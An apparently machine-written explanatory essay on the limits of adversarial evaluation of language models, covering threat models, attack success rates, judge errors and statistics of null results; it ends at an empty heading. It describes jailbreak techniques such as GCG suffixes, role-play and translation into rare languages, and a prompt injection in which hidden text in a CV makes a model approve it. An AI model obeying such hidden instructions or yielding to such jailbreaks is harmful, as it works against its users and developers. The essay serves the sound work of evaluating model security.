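# What a single adversarial evaluation can show about the security of an AI model

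## How an adversarial evaluation works and what is inferred from it

An adversarial evaluation of an AI model is a test in which people try to make the model do what its developer meant to prevent, and count how often they succeed. Most such tests concern large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Companies sell them as chatbots, coding assistants and office software. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and often put filters around them. Evaluators attack these safeguards to find weaknesses before malicious users do.

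Practitioners also call adversarial evaluation red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) traces the name to the US military, which was using it by the 1960s when modelling the behaviour of the Soviet Union. The term then spread to computer security, and from there to AI development. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it releases a model, and regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as the main empirical basis for their decisions.

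### How the test runs

A team begins by specifying the target system, including the exact version of the model, the system prompt (instructions the developer gives the model ahead of the user's message), the settings, the filters and any tools the model can use. An attacker can break different things in a model with access to a mailbox than in the same model when it can only chat. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, observed in 2025 that most exercises test the model alone, although many of the harms that worry people arise from the larger software around it.

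The team then writes down a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, access, knowledge and resources. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts the goals into four groups: making the system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information, and getting help that the developer has forbidden. Some attackers can only send messages, while others can alter the documents a model will read, the data it learns from, or the model itself. For *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners and found that threat models and the organisation's own circumstances shape an exercise most. A separate CSET guide to test design illustrates the role of the threat model with a bank vault. A bank that fears burglars gives its testers lockpicks and rope, while one that fears con men gives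 them personnel files. If the testers with lockpicks fail, the bank still does not know whether a con man could persuade a clerk to open the vault.

The team chooses attack classes within the threat model. An attack class is a group of attacks that a taxonomy treats as one kind. Many of these classes fall under one of two headings that people often confuse. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, a recipe site's chatbot might be instructed to discuss only cooking. A harmless jailbreak would be a user's request that it play a retired history teacher, if the chatbot then writes the user's essay on the Hanseatic League in that role.

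In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task, and these make the model act against its user's intent. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains invisible text instructing the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows the instruction. The attack can work because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

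Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. NIST's terms do not help much, since they include "direct" prompt injection, where the user is the attacker, and label the CV case "indirect". The difference matters to an evaluator because a jailbreaker uses the system directly, whereas someone who writes an injection may never touch it, and the victim is often the user. A team that types all its attacks into the chat window has not tested what happens when the model opens a file that contains an injection.

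The team then sends its attacks, which can be static or adaptive. In a static test, the attacks are fixed in advance. The team might write fifty off-topic requests for the recipe chatbot and have a script send them unchanged. In an adaptive test, the tester changes the attacks in response to the defence. If the chatbot refuses requests containing the word "history", the tester might ask what a Hanseatic merchant served at dinner, then how he paid for it, and have most of the essay by the fifth message. Static tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, and most of the available software uses them. When CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, it found that most of the tools that could run tests sent predetermined prompts through a predetermined sequence of steps.

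A judge decides which responses count as successes for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. Over half the tools in the CSET survey relied on AI judges, none explicitly provided for human scoring, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the scores were. Judges can disagree about the same response. If the recipe chatbot declines to write the essay but lists five important dates, one judge will record a success and another a refusal.

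Finally, the team divides the number of successes by the number of attack goals it tried and reports the result as an attack success rate. This rate measures security only under certain conditions, which Chouldechova and colleagues (2026) set out to specify in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the factors that can significantly change the outcome.

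### One week, 520 prompts

In a hypothetical evaluation, a team spends a week testing one version of one model. It writes 520 adversarial prompts, 130 in each of four attack classes: role-play, encoded text, translation into less common languages, and style instructions that make a refusal less likely. It sends each prompt once. The judge finds that no attack succeeded, which is called a null result, and the team concludes in its report that the model is secure.

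The team's test was not unusually small. As Kaur notes, AdvBench, one of the most widely cited public collections of adversarial prompts, also contains 520 prompts. But the team observed only that none of the 520 responses, from that version of the model in that week, counted as a success under its judge's rule. The team's sentence leaves out the prompts, attackers, attack classes and date, so a reader who accepts it makes four separate inferences, one for each omission.

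One inference is from the tested prompts to others of the same kinds. The team tried 130 role-play prompts, and people can write millions more with other characters and plots. How much 130 or 520 failed attempts show about the rest is partly a question of statistics, but even a large sample does not settle it if the model has learned to refuse particular wordings rather than what they ask for. Kaur calls the refusal of specific formulations "behavioral safety" and a robust avoidance of the harm itself "structural safety". Kaur takes published attacks that merely recast a request in the past tense or in another language as evidence that a model can have the first without the second.

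The sentence also leads readers to infer from this effort how the model would fare against a determined attacker. Such an attacker can work for longer than a week and write new prompts in response to the model's refusals. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses open to people with more time, resources or luck. Feffer and colleagues recommend that a team ask beforehand whether its resources realistically match the adversary's. A test with 520 prepared prompts may be a fair match for a teenager with a free evening, but not for a criminal group with three months and a budget.

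A further inference extends the results from the four kinds of attack tested to all kinds. The team never placed an instruction inside a document, so it has no direct evidence on prompt injection, and another 5,000 role-play prompts would not provide any. It also did not try long conversations in which each message builds on the last. Such gaps are seldom random. In the cases that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdsourced teams with limited time kept to areas where attacks were easy to produce, and may have left harder areas entirely untested. No team can test attacks that nobody has invented yet. NIST notes that new defences often look very powerful but soon prove weak against types of attack their designers did not foresee.

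The last inference is that a result from this week will still hold next month. It may not hold if the developer retrains the model, rewrites the system prompt or loosens a filter that was blocking too many harmless questions. Even if the developer changes nothing, attackers keep learning, and a technique published three weeks later can work against the same system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's testers, ends its list of eight lessons by saying that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete".

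These inferences can fail independently, and work that supports one may not support another. Testing more prompts from the same four classes strengthens only the conclusion about those classes. A skilled tester with a month to work comes closer to matching a determined attacker, but this doesn't show whether the results will hold later. Kaur gives a similar but shorter list of what any such inference needs: enough trials, test inputs that represent real use, and robustness that extends beyond the specific prompts. Kaur does not list time separately, though a later change in the model or its users could undermine the second and third conditions even if the test had met them.

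### How a snapshot becomes an assurance

Few evaluators would defend all four inferences if someone spelled them out. A 2025 CSET analysis, which grew out of a December 2024 workshop, helps explain why the sentence appears anyway. Red-teaming indicates a model's potential to fail, but people often treat the result as a guarantee. CSET's example is the promise "we will red-team this AI model for safety". The speaker means that testers will try to find out how safe the model is, but the listener hears that the model will be safe once they have finished. Testing alone does not make a model safer, even when it finds no flaws. CSET suggests treating the results as a "snapshot" of possible outcomes under specific conditions.

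In the example, the conditions are the 520 prompts, the model version, the judge and the week of testing. They are easily lost before the result reaches the public, even if nobody lies. The team's log contains every prompt and its response, while its summary contains a table with a zero in each row. The result then gets one line in the developer's release document and one adjective in the press release. CSET's guide to test design notes that summary figures compress the variation between individual prompts and responses, so a reader who has only the figure cannot check it.

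Feffer and colleagues examined six disclosed red-teaming exercises, surveyed research and read public comments to NIST. They concluded that public talk of red-teaming did more to calm regulators than to offer a concrete solution, and that presenting it as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater". They acknowledged that companies may test effectively in private, so their criticism is aimed more at how red-teaming is presented in public debate than at the testing itself.

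Kaur shows that if an evaluation's trials are roughly independent and none succeeds, the result puts an upper limit on the attack success rate, though only for prompts drawn in the same way. CSET therefore goes too far in holding that red-teaming of language models, as people currently practise it, cannot give any quantifiable results about risk.

### Why one success outweighs any number of failures

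Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, as CSET puts it, but cannot guarantee that none does. The reason is logical and has nothing to do with the skill of the team. Let *X* be the set of all inputs an attacker could send, and let *S(x)* mean that input *x* succeeds. The claim "this cannot happen" then has the form:

for every *x* in *X*, not *S(x)*.

A single successful input refutes the claim that every input in *X* fails. A failed attack confirms the claim for one input at most, and after 520 failures every other member of *X* remains untested. Testing them all is impossible. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different inputs of only ten tokens each. Even the 520 prompts the team sent may succeed if sent again, because many systems choose their words partly at random.

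Others must be able to reproduce the success, because a judge may have misread a response or the tester may have been talking to a different version of the model. Kaur quantifies this for the question of whether a model can produce a certain harmful output under any method of eliciting it. If the testing procedure reports a false success with probability *ε*, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 1/*ε*, which is 20 if false successes occur 5 per cent of the time. A null result leaves those odds roughly unchanged when the output is rare enough, because a model that can produce it is then almost as likely to give a null result as one that can't.

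All this concerns claims that a model "cannot" be made to misbehave, which are a poor starting point for present models. NIST cites a theoretical finding that if a model has any probability of an undesired behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. It still recommends testing, since a team can close off many routes and make an attack require more resources than most attackers will commit. Failed attacks do count as evidence for claims about how often an attack works or how much effort it takes. Kaur finds that when the harm would be fairly common in an unsafe model, a run with no successful attacks can be stronger evidence than a single success.

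A successful attack also shows only a limited amount, for the same reason. Suppose a 521st prompt gets through on the Monday after the team's week. This disproves the claim that the model cannot be broken, and no further testing of that version can change that. But the team does not yet know whether such prompts work one time in ten or one time in a million. It also does not know whether it has found a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, or a narrow one that works only for this request.

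## What an attack success rate measures

To learn whether prompts like the 521st work one time in ten or one time in a million, the team needs a rate, but rates are easy to misread. Suppose 26 of the 520 prompts had succeeded. The team would report an attack success rate of 5 per cent, which would be accurate for the prompts it sent that week. But most readers want to know whether the model is safer than a rival that scored 9 per cent, or whether last month's retraining helped, and the answer depends on prompts the team never sent.

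In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft compare attack success rates to the results of a drug trial. Suppose 65 per cent of the trial's patients survive three years on a new drug, against 40 per cent on the standard treatment. The claim that the new drug is better is about future patients, and the trial figures only estimate how those patients will fare. An attack success rate is also an estimate, but red-teaming studies often don't specify what it estimates.

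### The quantity behind the percentage

Three choices fix that quantity. The success criteria settle which responses count as harmful. The distribution of goals describes what attackers ask for, and how often. The conditions cover the attack itself, including what the attacker can see, how the model is set up and how many tries each goal gets. With one try per goal, the quantity is

*α* = the probability that the response to a goal picked at random from the distribution meets the success criteria.

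The team cannot observe *α* directly, because it has 520 prompts instead of the whole distribution and a judge instead of an expert who applies the success criteria without error.

The rate is the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that work, so a team can raise it by allowing more tries without improving any single attack. If a tester tries thirty role-plays to get the recipe chatbot to write the Hanseatic essay and one works, many papers record one goal achieved out of one, though a reader might expect one success in thirty.

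Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. A comparison of three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another fails this requirement, however large the trial. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure its own quantity. Even a perfectly accurate rate shows nothing about safety if the quantity is poorly chosen, for example if a team defines harm as any response containing the word "hibiscus".

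### One sample against 392

Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates on Meta's Llama 2 of 0.89 for their own jailbreak method and 0.31 for an established rival, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG appends a string of characters to a request and adjusts the string over 500 steps. To test GCG, Huang and colleagues generated and judged a single response to each request with its final string.

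Their own method leaves the request as it is and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They used 49 settings and drew eight responses from each, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model then chose the response that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed only that one. So 0.89 estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often a single response does. A request with only a 1 per cent chance of success per response would have a 98 per cent chance of at least one success in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, using strings from its intermediate steps.

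They then checked how much of the advantage came from the settings and how much from the extra tries, drawing 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate for single responses stayed near 0.2 in almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more of them went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and many requests with a small chance succeed at least once in 49 tries.

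In another experiment they sent 160 requests, without any jailbreak, to the smallest Llama 2 chat model and sampled 50 responses to each at a very high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The requests came from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, who had reported 88 per cent for the best method on that model, with about 50 tries, and less than 60 per cent for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some elaborate methods gained little over sampling repeatedly from the unmodified request.

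Few companies would run a chatbot at such a high temperature, but a similar result appears at a lower one. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach at 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models at home. With one response per request, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to none of their 50 unmodified requests. With 100 responses per request, their strictest judge counted a success for half of them, and an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42 per cent. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures are not a guide to current models. But for any system that chooses its words partly at random, the measured success rate can depend on how many responses are collected per request.

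### What more tries do to the rate

The effect of extra tries follows from a short calculation. If a prompt succeeds with probability *p* on each try, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

In the running example, suppose each of the 520 prompts has the same 5 per cent chance. After 25 tries per prompt, the expected share that has succeeded at least once is 1 − 0.95<sup>25</sup>, or 72 per cent. But the team's result would fit equally well if one prompt in twenty always worked and the others never did. In that case, the share stays at 5 per cent however many times the team tries each prompt. The truth may also be in between, for instance if half the prompts have a 10 per cent chance and the rest have none.

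| Tries per prompt | Every prompt has a 5% chance | Half have a 10% chance, half none | One in twenty always works, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 5% |
| 25 | 72% | 46% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 5% |

The team sent each prompt only once, so the data can't show which column is right. Resending the 26 successful prompts would help and would take little effort. If all of them succeed again, the last column is close to the truth. If only one or two do, most of the first successes were due to chance, and an attacker who kept retrying could expect many more.

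The spread of chances of success across prompts matters in real tests too. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used two methods to attack GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, with 159 harmful requests. One method randomly changed letters and capitals in the request, while the other used a trained model to write misleading endings for it. The trained model did better on the first try, so a comparison that stopped there would have rated it the more dangerous method. Random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth try, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93 per cent of the requests, against 75 per cent for the trained model.

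Feng and colleagues also developed a way to predict such results from fewer tries. They assume the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not succeeded after *N* tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*<sup>−*a*</sup>, where *a* depends on how many requests have chances close to zero. If *a* is 0.5, an attacker must quadruple the tries to halve the number of requests that have not succeeded. With 100 tries per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries to within 1.7 percentage points on average.

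The obvious alternative, putting each request's observed success rate into the formula above, missed by 12 points. This method treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed. But a request that succeeds once in 500 tries on average will usually fail 100 times in a row, and it has an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

A prompt can be counted as successful if any of its *k* tries succeeds, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting it only if all *k* succeed. The two rules give very different results for a prompt that works half the time. In ten tries, the chance of at least one success is 99.9 per cent, and the chance of ten successes is 0.1 per cent.

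Teams can also pool different versions of an attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the best of three versions of one attack achieved 69 per cent of the goals on a small open model, while the three together achieved 88 per cent.

The right rule for counting successes depends on the test's threat model. Someone at home with a chatbot can ask a hundred times and keep the best answer, so any success counts. The job applicant who puts invisible text in a CV may get only one chance, so the single-try rate describes that risk better. Retrying can also be risky, because a provider may notice and block a user who sends hundreds of nearly identical requests, as Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*.

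### Prompts that are not really harmful

A rate can also mislead because of what the testers asked for. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. When sent once without a jailbreak, the requests succeeded between 31 and 52 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In categories such as adult content, the rate reached 80 to 94 per cent on some models. Rates this high could mean either that the models were very unsafe or that the requests were not very harmful.

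Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that the policies did not forbid on any reasonable reading. One was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" They also compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy at the time, which banned campaigning and lobbying. They judged that answering one of the ten would clearly break the policy and answering two clearly would not. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked only whether the model could do something. The model answered a request for persuasive scripts to use on calls to constituents with a template that had blanks for the candidate's name and office. Chu and colleagues had cited a success rate above 80 per cent in this category as evidence that jailbreaks worked despite OpenAI's ban.

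Comparisons between categories have a similar weakness. If a model answers more of the adult-content requests than of the hate-speech requests, it may be weaker on adult content, or the testers may have written harder requests about hate speech. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate exam in the other. Comparing the two rates makes sense if both sets of requests reflect what real users ask, since the rates then describe how often each kind of misconduct occurs in practice.

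### When the judge is wrong

Even with well-chosen goals and a sensible counting rule, the rate depends on the judge. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly counts. With one try per goal, the rate that a team should expect to observe is

expected rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable, with *α* = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each. The first system nevertheless scores 0.46 and the second 0.60. These numbers arise if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Out of 100 responses from the first, it recognises 38 of the 50 real successes and wrongly adds 8 failures, which makes 46. Out of 100 from the second, it recognises 45 and adds 15, which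 makes 60. A buyer who saw only the two scores would choose the first system for no good reason. A team that has measured both error rates on each system can undo the damage by solving the formula for *α*:

*α* = (expected rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 0.5 for both systems. The overall accuracy of 80 per cent would not have been enough for the correction.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If the judge in the running example wrongly counts 5 per cent of refusals as successes, the team should expect to record 26 successes from a model that refused all 520 prompts. Repeated tries make this worse, because each try gives the judge another chance to err. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and whose errors are independent, would count 39.5 per cent of an attack's goals as achieved after 50 tries each, even if every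 try had failed.

Crude judges can be much worse than that. One such judge is a phrase-searching rule that counts any response as a success if it lacks wording such as "I'm sorry". Nguyen and colleagues applied this rule to an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and got a success rate of 96 per cent across three models. A language model with written scoring instructions put the rate at 2.7 per cent. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 responses the researchers checked only translated the request back into English. The rule counts such a response as a success because it contains no apology, even though it gives no help with the request.

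Better judges also disagree. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected responses from Llama 2 and its successor Llama 3 to the 520 AdvBench prompts, and had eight judges from published studies score the same texts. Under the GCG attack, the first author, labelling by hand, counted 22 successes for Llama 2 and 26 for Llama 3. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark gave Llama 2 the higher success rate, at 4.4 per cent against 1.9, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama 3 the higher rate, at 7.7 per cent against 3.5.

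The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama 3, most of them fake news or fake reviews. The moderation tool scored each response without the request and flagged 32 refusals, mostly because they mentioned the bombs or weapons the model was declining to help with. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 GCG responses, but nearly all of these were failures. The 112 disputed responses contained 39 of the 48 successes that the human found.

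Part of the disagreement is about what harm means, so greater accuracy will not remove it. A model asked for fake news might produce an obviously silly headline about a car that runs on pizza, which complies with the request but will harm nobody. Wan and colleagues found that researchers seldom say whether they are counting compliance or harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge. One person assigned the hand labels using one written standard, and Wan and colleagues present them as a reference point rather than as the truth.

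### Noise from small samples and small details

A rate also varies by chance. Beyer and colleagues note that common collections of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 items, and that researchers often use a subset. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 58 per cent. The team's 26 successes in 520 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 3 to 7 per cent. In one of its four classes, with only 130 prompts, a measured rate of 5 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of 2 to 10 per cent. A count of zero needs a separate calculation. These ranges account only for chance in which prompts were sampled, and they assume that the prompts are a random sample of the goals that matter.

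Technical details that few papers report can shift the rate further. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on a version of Llama 3 several times, changing only details that careful researchers might choose differently, such as the template that wraps the user's message or the numerical precision of the model. The rate ranged from 71 to 85 per cent. When they left out the system prompt, it fell to 47 per cent. In a test on Llama 2, failing to account for one invisible space at the start of the model's answer cut the rate from 91 to 63 per cent.

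Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a public set of 313 harmful prompts, an automated judge rated about 88 per cent of o1's responses safe and 79 per cent of Claude's, a statistically significant difference. When people checked the responses, the figures were 92 and 90 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant. Beyer and colleagues add that the comparison's wider conclusions still stood, because its authors had also run larger internal tests.

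They grant that research can progress with noisy measurements. A test with 50 prompts takes little effort to run, and it is enough when the effect is large. The results of Wan and colleagues support this. Besides GCG, they tested an attack that alters the model's internal workings to suppress refusals. All eight judges gave it a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's on both models. A gap that large can be detected even with a poor judge and a modest sample, whereas the gap between 5 and 9 per cent may not be.

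### Finding flaws without measuring them

Many red-teamers would reply that they are trying to find flaws so that developers can fix them, not to measure anything, and that one working attack is useful whether it succeeds once in five tries or once in five hundred. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that not all red-teaming can or should produce measurements, and they exempt work that aims to show that a problem exists or to find problems nobody had thought of. They object when someone turns the results into a rate and uses it to rank systems or attacks. The team with 26 successes can give the developer 26 transcripts without worrying about estimates, but it needs all of the above before it tells a customer that its model is safer than the rival with the 9 per cent attack success rate.

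The exemption does not remove the need for success criteria, because someone still has to decide whether a transcript belongs on a list of flaws. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two of the judges flagged the story for violence, and two others treated it as parody.

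## What a failed attack proves

When all of a team's attacks fail, the usual formula for a confidence interval gives a range from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that the model is unbreakable, whether the team made five attempts or 520. Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand offered them the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in *n* independent cases, its rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For the team's 520 failed prompts, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174.

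### Where the limit comes from

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, derives the rule for surgeons in a few lines. As with repeated tries of one prompt, *n* independent attacks that each succeed with probability *p* all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would have only a 5 per cent chance:

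(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true success rate were above 0.57 per cent, fewer than one in twenty tests like the team's would end without a success. The probability that the rate is below 0.57 per cent also depends on what the team knew about the model beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent.

The limit rises quickly as the sample shrinks. It is 2.3 per cent for any one of the team's four attack classes, each with 130 prompts. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with up to 4 such outcomes in 1,000 operations, or up to 120 in 1,000.

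Using the limit as an estimate is pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several limits. If the team averaged the limits for its four classes, it would get 2.3 per cent, although the 520 prompts together limit the average rate to 0.57 per cent. Using the limit as an estimate also distorts comparisons between models. A rival model that let through one attack in 500 has an estimated rate of 0.2 per cent. A buyer who compared that with the team's limit of 0.57 per cent would prefer the rival, although it did worse on a test of almost the same size. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means starting from what is already known and updating it with the new data.

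### What the rule assumes

Two attacks are independent if knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of the other. Prompts from a single template are rarely independent, because a model that has learned to refuse the template will refuse all of them. The team may therefore learn little more from 130 such prompts than from a handful.

Teams can also be unclear about whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur discusses an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model, in which four of 328 harmful prompts drew a response scored as worse than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response matters more to users, because they receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate it from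 the report. They also can't treat the responses as independent, because about half the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful.

The test prompts must also be drawn from the same distribution as the attacks the claim is about. Suppose a model misbehaves only on inputs that testers almost never send but users send all the time. The test will probably find nothing, even though the harm rate in use could be close to 100 per cent. Kaur points out that a null result therefore sets no upper limit on harm in deployment unless the team has some reason to think the test prompts resemble the real ones.

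Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages. But most of those users were not attacking anything, so the comparison does not show that the collections differ from real attacks. Showing that would require a large public record of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

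### How much a clean result should change a reader's mind

Suppose now that the prompts do meet both conditions. Kaur considers a reader who is unsure whether a model's harm rate is 0.1 per cent or half that, since a 50 per cent reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A model with the higher rate has a 59.4 per cent chance of passing all 520 prompts, which is 0.999<sup>520</sup>. A model with the lower rate has a 77.1 per cent chance. Dividing the riskier model's chance by the safer model's gives the likelihood ratio of the null result:

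[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]<sup>520</sup> = 0.77.

The reader multiplies the odds of the higher rate before the test by this ratio, 0.77. If the two rates seemed equally likely at first, the probability of the higher one falls from 50 to about 44 per cent. The change is small because 0.77 is close to 1, which would leave the odds unchanged.

The table gives the same calculation for other rates, with Kaur's figures converted from bits to likelihood ratios. In each row, the safer model has half the harm rate of the riskier one. A ratio below 1 favours the safer model.

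| Harm rate of riskier model | Its chance of passing all 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio if no prompt succeeds | Likelihood ratio if exactly one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

If a model's harm rate is either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, passing all 520 prompts cuts the odds that the rate is 1 per cent almost fourteenfold, because a model with that rate should fail about five times. The same result barely changes the odds when the possible rates are 0.01 and 0.005 per cent, since even the riskier model would usually pass.

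For a test of this size, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed harm whenever the riskier rate is above 0.133 per cent. To see why, let *r* be the safer rate divided by the riskier one. On a logarithmic scale, *n* failed attacks count for the safer model by about *np*(1 − *r*). A single harm counts for the riskier model by ln(1/*r*), because that model is 1/*r* times as likely to produce it, but the other 519 failures still count for the safer one. The net evidence from one harm is therefore about ln(1/*r*) − *np*(1 − *r*). It equals the evidence from a clean result in size when

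*p* = ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)],

which is 0.133 per cent for *n* = 520 and *r* = 0.5. "Stronger" here refers only to size. Once the riskier rate exceeds about 0.27 per cent, a single harm in 520 prompts is itself evidence for the safer model, because the riskier one should have produced more. None of this rescues the claim that the harm is impossible, which one reproduced success still refutes.

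How small the likelihood ratio needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur shows that a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a ratio of 0.01 or less. If no prompt succeeds, reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts when the riskier rate is 1 per cent, 9,204 when it is 0.1 per cent and 92,097 when it is 0.01 per cent.

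At some point, the number of prompts required is out of reach. Kaur sets the limit at 100,000 for the sake of argument. A clean result on that many prompts cannot halve the odds if the riskier rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm is this rare, since the rates for help with chemical or biological weapons, for example, are disputed and mostly unmeasured. But if one is, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. A more sensitive judge that counts borderline responses as well as fully harmful ones could also help a team learn more from the same number of prompts, if unsafe models give borderline responses much more often.

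### Attacks that also work on safe models

So far each prompt has had a small chance of success. Skilled attackers succeed far more often, and one might expect their failures to be correspondingly more reassuring. Kaur shows that this depends on how often the same attack would succeed against a model that is acceptably safe. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the attack's success rate on unsafe models and *q*<sub>0</sub> its success rate on safe ones. The likelihood ratio of a single failure is

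(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>).

If an attack succeeds on 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, the ratio of its failure rates is 0.1/0.9, so one failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. The team would need about 4,400 of its ordinary prompts to cut the odds as much in the case of 0.1 against 0.05 per cent. If the attack succeeds on 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, and one failure cuts the odds only by a factor of 1.5. Even five failures in a row cut the odds less than one failure of the more selective attack. Kaur invented these percentages to illustrate the point.

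An attack can succeed on a safe model if the request is not really harmful, as with the question about adult dating apps, or if the judge is too lenient. Both problems raise the attack success rate, which can make a poor test look powerful.

The team cannot learn *q*<sub>1</sub> from a model that resisted every attack. It needs a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. For example, it could send its 520 prompts to a version of the model without safety training. If none succeeds there either, the fault probably lies in the test. Perhaps the script garbled the prompts, or the judge missed the harmful answers. If 200 succeed, the team knows that its test can find the weakness, and its null result on the real target becomes some evidence that the target lacks it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how their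 tests perform on them.

A control can also mislead. A model with no safeguards is easy to break, so a test that breaks it may still miss a subtle gap in the safeguards of the model that customers use. The success rate on safe models is even harder to measure, because the team would first have to show that some model is safe. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value of *q*<sub>0</sub>, so that the team understates its evidence instead of overstating it.

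### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

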